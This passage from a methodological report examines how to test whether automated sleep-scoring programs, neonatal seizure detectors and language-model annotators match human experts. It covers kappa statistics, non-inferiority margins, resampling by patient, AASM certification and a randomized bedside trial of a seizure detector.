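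### What equal kappas can hide

Even with independent errors, the same κ can come from very different programs. In the balanced test with experts who err on 10% of cases, each of these has a κ of 0.64 with an expert:

- a program that errs on a random 10% of cases
- a program that never raises a false alarm but misses one ill person in five
- a program that finds every ill person but flags one healthy person in five
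- a program that labels the recordings of four patients in five perfectly and labels the fifth patient's at random

The people the second program misses could all have the same rare form of the disease. The last program would be dangerous in a clinic unless someone could recognise the patients it fails on.

Only results for each patient reveal failures that cluster in a few patients. By this measure, Somnolyzer compares well with humans. Its κ with the majority ranged from 0.52 to 0.89 over the 95 nights, while the human scorers' ranged from 0.28 to 0.88. Some extreme human values were likely because there were about seven times as many of them, but a program that failed badly on a few patients would have had a minimum below 0.52. SOMNUS performs less evenly across groups of patients. Its F1 score, averaged over the stages, was 0.87 in a collection of recordings from teenagers and 0.69 in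 one with narcolepsy patients.

A weak result on a rare stage barely affects the overall κ. If the program on the invented night of 1,000 epochs had labeled its 50 N1 epochs as N2, its κ would have fallen only from 0.71 to 0.68, but its report would have shown no N1 sleep at all.

Some epochs also matter more than others. Doctors treat a short REM latency, the time from falling asleep to the first REM epoch, as one sign of narcolepsy. If the first REM epoch comes 80 minutes after sleep onset, but a program wrongly labels one epoch REM at ten minutes, the reported latency is wrong by 70 minutes. That error changes κ over 1,000 epochs by about 0.001.

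Choo and colleagues' clinical measures show this effect. The program's κ for sleep staging was at least as high as the humans', but its results for individual measures were mixed. The table gives intraclass correlations over the 86 patients:

| Measure | Two human sources | Program and hospital | Program and outside technologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sleep time | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Time in N1 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
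| Time taken to fall asleep | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Time from sleep onset to REM | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Apneas and hypopneas per hour | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Number of hypopneas | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Number of arousals | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.74 |

The program did well on totals over the whole night, where scattered errors cancel out, and worse on the two latencies, each of which depends on a single epoch. It counted hypopneas and arousals much less reliably than the humans did. But its hourly rate of breathing events was good, probably because an apnea that it labels a hypopnea still counts towards the total.

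After the hospital's technologists reviewed the program's scoring, its correlation with the human average rose from 0.86 to 0.96 for REM latency and from 0.46 to 0.89 for arousals. The same technologists had supplied half of the human average, which inflates the correlations after review. Choo and colleagues recommend that an expert check the first sleep and REM epochs that the program finds.

Dei Rossi and colleagues compared SOMNUS with the human scoring of 6,633 nights from a hospital in Bern. For a 50-year-old woman with no breathing events or limb movements, SOMNUS found on average 9 minutes less sleep than the human scorers did. The errors for individual stages were larger but partly cancelled out, with 37 minutes too much N2 and 23 minutes too little N3. Dei Rossi and colleagues write that the program also overestimated N1, but their table gives an underestimate of 28 minutes. The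 table must be right, because the stage errors add up to the error in total sleep only if its figure is used. SOMNUS also found about five fewer stage changes per hour, which would make broken sleep look smoother than it is. Some of these differences may reflect how Bern's scorers distinguish N2 from N3, since only one hospital supplied the reference.

### The case for parity

Clinics already accept the scoring of whichever qualified technologist is on duty, without requiring proof that it matches the truth. In practice, a clinic needs to know whether replacing the technologist with a program would change the results more than replacing one technologist with another. Comparing the program's κ with the experts' κ addresses that question directly. In Bakker and colleagues' group of nine scorers, κ between two humans ranged from 0.46 to 0.79, while κ between Somnolyzer and the same nine people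 ranged from 0.62 to 0.71. A patient was therefore less likely to get an unusual scoring from the program than from a randomly chosen expert.

Comparing a program with many scorers also addresses much of the objection about copied habits. A program can learn one laboratory's habits, but Somnolyzer agreed well with three panels from many sleep centres, on nights not used in its training. Most of its training labels also followed an older scoring manual. It therefore could not have copied the test scorers' personal quirks, but it could still share mistakes common to the whole profession, which adding more scorers would not reveal.

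Defenders can reply that a critic who suspects such mistakes needs some way to identify them. Where a biopsy or a later diagnosis shows the correct answer, testers can score the machine and the experts against it and don't need the parity argument. In sleep staging, nobody has a better standard than a group of experts, so the critic can't show that the program is wrong on epochs where the whole group agrees with it. This is a good reason to trust a program as much as the group on those epochs. It doesn't help with the hypopneas in Singapore, where the two human experts agreed well with each other and the program disagreed with both.

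The program's clearest advantage is consistency. With fixed settings, it gives the same recording the same labels every time, whereas the technologists in the 2016 study changed some of their own labels when they looked again months later. It also saved time in Singapore, where manual scoring took 71 minutes per patient, and running the program and reviewing its output took 32.

But a consistent program also repeats its errors. Human scorers err in different directions, so their errors partly cancel across many clinics, while a program used in all of them makes the same error everywhere. If SOMNUS underestimates deep sleep by 23 minutes, a drug trial that uses it before and after treatment can still measure the change with little loss of accuracy, because the error is largely the same both times. But a clinic that compares its results with normal values from human scoring would find too little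 deep sleep in one patient after another.

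## How should a claim of parity be tested?

A fair test of parity compares the classifier and the experts on the same patients and against the same reference, with a limit set in advance on how much worse the classifier may perform. Researchers can set aside one expert at a time for the comparison, or put the classifier in an expert's place on the panel.

### Leaving one expert out

Suppose experts A, B and C have all labelled the same recordings. The tester measures how well A agrees with B and C, then how well the machine agrees with B and C, and takes the difference. The tester repeats this for B and for C, and averages the three differences.

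In an invented example with three human raters, κ is 0.80 between A and B, 0.76 between A and C, and 0.72 between B and C. The machine's κ is 0.70 with A, 0.68 with B and 0.66 with C.

| Expert set aside | That expert's mean κ with the other two | Machine's mean κ with the same two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.67 | −0.11 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.68 | −0.08 |
| C | 0.74 | 0.69 | −0.05 |

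On average, the machine's κ is 0.08 lower than an expert's. Bakker and colleagues made this comparison with larger panels and used the majority of the remaining scorers as the reference. Three experts are too few for a majority reference, because the two who remain may disagree.

This method cannot reveal errors that the machine shares with the whole panel. It can also mislead if the tester uses percentage agreement. On the nights that ten scorers marked for breathing events, a program that marked nothing would agree with a scorer on about 95% of the seconds, slightly more often than another scorer would.

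### Putting the machine on the panel

In a replacement test, the tester calculates the panel's κ, replaces one expert with the machine and calculates κ again. If the raters use each label about equally often, Fleiss' kappa is close to the average κ over all pairs, so the panel in the example starts at 0.76. It drops to 0.69 when the machine replaces A, 0.71 when it replaces B and 0.73 when it replaces C.

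The average drop is 0.05, two thirds of the 0.08 gap in the table, because one of the three pairs on each new panel still consists of two humans. With n experts,

change in panel κ ≈ (2/n) × (machine's mean κ with the experts − experts' mean κ with one another)

A drop of 0.05 on a panel of ten would therefore mean that the machine's κ was 0.25 lower than the experts'. Readers need to know the size of the panel to interpret the result.

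Several groups that build seizure detectors for newborn babies have used replacement tests. Most seizures in newborns cause no visible movements, so doctors look for them on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Two collections of these recordings each have labels from three experts. *Interobserver agreement for neonatal seizure detection using multichannel EEG* (Stevenson, Clancy and colleagues, 2015) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.83 among experts from three institutions who marked 4,066 hours from 70 babies. *A dataset of neonatal EEG recordings with seizure annotations* (Stevenson, Tapani and colleagues, 2019) made the other collection public. It has about an hour from each of 79 babies in Helsinki, and its experts had a κ of 0.77.

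In *Scaling convolutional neural networks achieves expert-level seizure detection in neonatal EEG*, Hogan, Mathieson and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on recordings from 202 babies and tested it on two separate sets, the Helsinki collection and recordings from 51 babies from Cork. Replacing an expert with the network lowered κ by 0.082 in Helsinki and 0.094 in Cork. If these figures are averages over the three experts, the formula implies that the network's κ with an expert was 0.12 to 0.14 lower than the experts' κ with one another. They nevertheless concluded that the network had reached expert level, because the 95% interval for each change just included 0.

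### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

An interval that includes 0 means that the data are compatible with no difference. The same data may also be compatible with a large one. Tapani, Nevalainen and colleagues (2022), in *Validating an SVM-based neonatal seizure detection algorithm*, used the same rule with two experts and another detector, which they tested before and after retraining it on more varied recordings. The table shows all four results, with negative numbers meaning that the machine agreed less well than an expert:

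| Detector and test | Babies | Change in κ (95% interval) | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapani and colleagues, before retraining | 18 | −0.084 (−0.226 to −0.003) | Inferior |
| Tapani and colleagues, after retraining | 18 | −0.077 (−0.232 to 0.002) | Non-inferior |
| Hogan and colleagues, Cork | 51 | −0.094 (−0.189 to 0.005) | Expert level |
| Hogan and colleagues, Helsinki | 79 | −0.082 (−0.156 to 0.002) | Expert level |

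The results before and after retraining are almost the same, but one passed and the other failed. The interval for the detector that passed also extends lower, to −0.232.

Under this rule, a machine can pass because the study was too small. If Hogan and colleagues had tested twice as many babies in Cork and found the same average change, the interval would have run from about −0.16 to −0.03, and the network would have failed.

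A non-inferiority test avoids this problem. It uses a margin set in advance, for example a drop in κ of 0.05. The machine passes only if the whole interval lies above −0.05, so passing is harder in a small study, where the interval is wide. None of the four results in the table would have passed, even with a margin of 0.15. An equivalence test also sets an upper limit, so it can fail a machine that agrees with the experts better than they agree with one another.

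The tester has to set the margin before seeing the interval, because afterwards anyone can pick a margin that the interval satisfies. Statistics alone cannot determine how large the margin should be. A drop of 0.05 in κ may be harmless if it comes from brief, doubtful events but serious if it comes from one baby whose seizures the machine never finds. A clinic may do better to set the margin on a measure it acts on, such as minutes of seizure per hour.

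### A margin taken from the experts

Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, proposed a rule that sets the margin from the experts' labels. They draw many random samples of the data and calculate the experts' κ in each. The margin is the distance from the mean of these values down to their 2.5th percentile. In each sample they also replace each expert in turn with the machine and average the changes in κ. The machine passes if the 5th percentile of these averages is above minus the margin.

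They compared this rule with others on 116 simulated groups of 30 raters. Some raters were accurate and the rest were not, and a good rule should pass only the accurate ones. The score is the share of correct decisions, with more weight on the groups that had many accurate raters:

| Rule for passing | Score |
|---|---|
| Average change in Fleiss' kappa is within the margin | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| The same rule, with AC1 in place of κ | 0.80 to 0.99 |
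| Change is within the margin for most experts replaced | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Change is within the margin for every expert replaced | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Change is within the margin for at least one expert replaced | 0.66 |
| κ with the experts' majority is at least in the range of the experts' κ with one another | 0.84 to 0.88 |
| Everyone passes | 0.66 |

Requiring success against only one expert was almost the same as passing everyone. The lower AC1 scores came from groups in which seizures were rare. The simulated raters labelled each moment independently, whereas real seizures last from seconds to many minutes. Kljajic and colleagues say the rules may behave differently with other raters and data.

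They also tried the rules on a detector that the Helsinki group had published in 2019, which an earlier validation study had called non-inferior by a different criterion. It failed the non-inferiority test, because the 5th percentile of its change was −0.176 and the margin for the Helsinki babies was 0.077. It passed the rule that compares the machine's κ with the majority to the experts' κ with one another, but that rule favours the machine.

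Hogan and colleagues' network would also fail this rule on the Helsinki babies, since its average drop of 0.082 is already larger than 0.077. Robert Hogan and John O'Toole co-wrote both papers.

This margin still reflects the uncertainty in the experts' κ rather than how much harm a clinic can accept, so it depends on the size of the study. With a quarter as many babies, the margin would be about twice as wide, though the interval for the machine would widen too. A machine that is slightly worse than the experts therefore has a better chance of passing in a small study than in a large one.

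### Patients and experts as the sample

The three experts marked 4,066 hours, or 14.6 million seconds. Treating every second as an independent case would give their κ of 0.83 a 95% interval only about 0.002 wide. Stevenson and colleagues resampled by baby instead and got an interval from 0.77 to 0.87, almost 50 times as wide.

To resample by patient with a bootstrap, the tester draws 70 babies at random from the 70 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and includes each drawn baby's entire recording. The tester calculates κ, repeats this 1,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For a parity test, the tester calculates the machine's κ and the experts' κ from the same draw and records the difference, because an easy group of patients raises both.

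Resampling by patient is necessary because seconds from the same baby are alike. A baby with unusual seizures can account for thousands of errors, and a hundred more hours from that baby would reveal little about others. About half the 70 babies had no seizures, so fewer than 70 affect how well the experts agree about seizures. The same reasoning applies to sleep epochs.

Resampling patients does not account for the choice of experts. An interval for the Helsinki babies describes how the machine compares with the three experts who labelled them. All three came from one centre, which Stevenson and colleagues acknowledge limits how far the labels generalize. Three other experts could have set a much lower or higher standard, given how widely κ varied between pairs of Sleep Revolution scorers.

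A tester could resample the experts as well, but three experts give only ten different panels, nine of which include the same person more than once. A study with three experts can therefore show parity with those three people at most, and would need many experts from many centres to claim parity with experts in general.

### Tests for language models that label data

Researchers increasingly use large language models, the type of program behind chatbots, to label text and images that people used to label. This has led to formal tests of whether a model can replace a human annotator.

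*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a procedure that leaves out one annotator at a time and tests whether the model matches the remaining annotators at least as well as the omitted person does, within a margin that depends on whether the annotators are experts or less skilled. The model passes if its winning rate, the share of annotators for whom it meets this standard, is at least 0.5.

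The Statistical Turing Test, from *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), replaces each annotator in turn with the model and uses a bootstrap to estimate how the panel's agreement changes. The model passes if agreement neither rises nor falls by more than a set margin, which comes from the difference in agreement between two groups of humans.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, dropped the requirement that the same people label every item. For each item, their test draws three human labels at random, replaces one with the model's label and compares the agreement of the two panels. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is nearly the same as Fleiss' kappa when no labels are missing. For panels of three,

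margin = 0.1 × (1 − agreement among the humans)

The model passes if the change in agreement plus the margin is above 0 in at least 95% of the bootstrap samples. The default margin allows a model to increase the humans' disagreement by a tenth.

This is much stricter than the rules used for seizure detectors. With a κ of 0.77, the margin for the Helsinki babies would be 0.023, less than a third of the network's average drop.

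Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 collections of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. One collection also had known correct labels, so the verdicts could be checked. On that collection, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as an average human, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

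A model can also pass when the humans barely agree, and in the test of Omar and colleagues even random labels can. Replacing one of three panel members with random labels leaves only one pair of humans, so the panel's agreement falls by about two thirds. If the humans' agreement is 0.30, random labels fail because the drop of 0.20 exceeds the margin of 0.07, but if it is 0.05, they pass because the drop of 0.03 is within the margin of 0.095. In simulations, random labels began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when it is at least 0.2.

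That advice matters in sleep medicine, where the ten scorers of breathing events had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.05 for mixed apneas. A program that placed mixed apneas at random through the night could therefore be declared equal to experts.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts each. Thirteen models, 165 online workers and the three authors applied the same written instructions. The authors did not discuss hard cases with one another, because the models could not have taken part.

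Nakamura and colleagues define equivalence by two patterns rather than a margin. Models should agree with humans about as well as humans agree with one another, and disagree on the same texts that divide humans. All but one older, weaker model showed the first pattern, and the second pattern also held. Nakamura and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous texts and rules, because clearer instructions raised agreement both among humans and between humans and models.

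That second pattern is weak evidence of equal skill, because a less skilled labeller would also make most of its mistakes on hard cases. The experiment with clearer instructions would be worth repeating in sleep scoring. If a clearer rule for N1 made human scorers agree more with each other but did not make the program agree more with them, the earlier parity would have hidden a difference in skill.

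Most of the procedures carry over to clinical scoring, with some changes:

- The bootstrap has to draw patients. These tests draw items, which is reasonable for separate texts but not for neighbouring epochs. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items often suffice, which for a sleep study would mean closer to 100 patients than 100 epochs.
- Rare events need a chance-corrected measure, or a program that never flags anything may pass.
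- The margins need a clinical justification. Omar and colleagues chose theirs because it worked well in simulations of labelling tasks, where a wrong label does not delay anyone's treatment.

The test of Omar and colleagues would suit clinics where different technologists score different nights, provided at least three people score each one.

### Certification of sleep software

The AASM, which writes the scoring rules for sleep, now tests commercial programs itself. In 2023 it began a pilot that covered only sleep stages. To create the pilot's standard, it had nine technologists and two physicians score more than 100 recordings from many institutions. Several of these scorers also belonged to the panel whose labels the AASM uses in its training programme.

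The full programme opened in 2026 and also covers arousals, breathing events and limb movements. According to AASM's *Autoscoring Certification Program*, the test set has more than 140 recordings of adult patients from accredited sleep centres, and 14 registered technologists set the standard. A company can apply for all four tasks or for single ones, and a certificate lasts three years. In October 2026, EnsoData's EnsoSleep v8.3 became the first program with full certification.

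AASM says that certified software performs at a level comparable to human scoring. Its public description of the programme does not include the measure used, the pass mark or how the technologists compare with one another, and gives an email address for requesting the standards. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether "comparable" means a non-inferiority test or a fixed score. The public list names the certified program but gives no scores, so it does not help in choosing between two programs that pass.

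Certification differs from clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most sleep software reaches the US market through the FDA's 510(k) process, which requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to an existing one. AASM argues that applicants tend to rely on their own data, often from small samples and routine cases. Its own programme tests every product on recordings that AASM chose. Certification is meant to complement clearance, and AASM accepts only software that has 510(k) clearance or has been submitted for it.

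In the published sleep studies, developers tested their own software. Independent testing on a common set of recordings removes that weakness, although the AASM has an interest in presenting its programme as the stronger check.

### A trial at the bedside

A parity test compares labels, but a hospital also needs to know what happens when staff use the program. *A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition* (Pavel, Rennie and colleagues, 2020) examined this in a randomized trial of ANSeR, a seizure detector, in eight hospitals in Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK.

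The detector had already done well when its labels were compared with those of experts. *Validation of an automated seizure detection algorithm for term neonates* tested it at nine thresholds on recordings from 70 babies, on which two human experts had a κ of 0.85. The detector agreed best with an expert at a threshold of 0.4. For the trial, Pavel and colleagues accepted some loss of agreement and set the threshold at 0.5 because they feared that staff would silence an alarm that was often wrong.

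The researchers randomly assigned 264 babies who had seizures or were at high risk of them, and analysed 258. All the babies had continuous EEG monitoring. In one group, a bedside laptop also displayed the detector's seizure probability and sounded an alarm. Staff recorded every hour whether they had recognized a seizure. Afterwards, two experts who did not know which group a baby was in marked the seizures on the EEG. A seizure counted only if their marks overlapped for at least 30 seconds.

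| Outcome | With detector | Without | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours with seizures that staff recognized | 177 of 268 (66.0%) | 177 of 391 (45.3%) | 20.8 (3.6 to 37.1) |
| Babies with seizures whom staff identified | 26 of 32 (81.3%) | 34 of 38 (89.5%) | −8.2 (−25.0 to 7.7) |
| Babies identified as having seizures who had none | 36.6% | 22.7% | 13.9 (−5.2 to 32.7) |
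| Babies with seizures given an unneeded seizure drug | 37.5% | 31.6% | 5.9 (−14.0 to 26.3) |
| Babies without seizures given a seizure drug | 10.4% | 4.3% | 6.1 (−0.3 to 13.5) |

Pavel and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling babies within each hospital and group. Staff with the detector recognized more of the hours in which seizures occurred, but the gain was smaller than the 25 points the trial was designed to detect. They were no better at identifying which babies had seizures.

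A κ between the detector and the experts could not have predicted this combination, because it would have been the same whether staff responded to the alarms or ignored them. Staff in the detector group failed to identify six babies with seizures, although the detector had raised an alarm for four of them. A κ also does not measure how well staff manage without help, which affected the detector's benefit. At weekends, staff recognized 73% of seizure hours with the detector and 37% without it, compared with 63% and 47% on weekdays. Pavel and colleagues suggest that fewer EEG specialists were available at weekends, although they compared weekends with weekdays only after the trial.

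They also concluded from non-significant differences in drug use that the detector was safe and did not lead to unnecessary drug treatment. This is the same mistake as treating an interval that includes 0 as evidence of parity. Among babies with seizures, the data are compatible with a 26-point rise in unnecessary treatment, and among babies without seizures the interval only just includes 0. To support a claim of safety, the trial would have needed a margin for extra drug treatment and enough babies to rule out a larger increase.

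Better recognition of seizures also does not prove that the babies fared better. Among babies with seizures, the median total time in seizure was 32 minutes with the detector and 47 minutes without it, but the interval for the difference ran from 38 minutes less to 16 minutes more with the detector. The trial did not report on the children's later development, and follow-up was still under way at publication.
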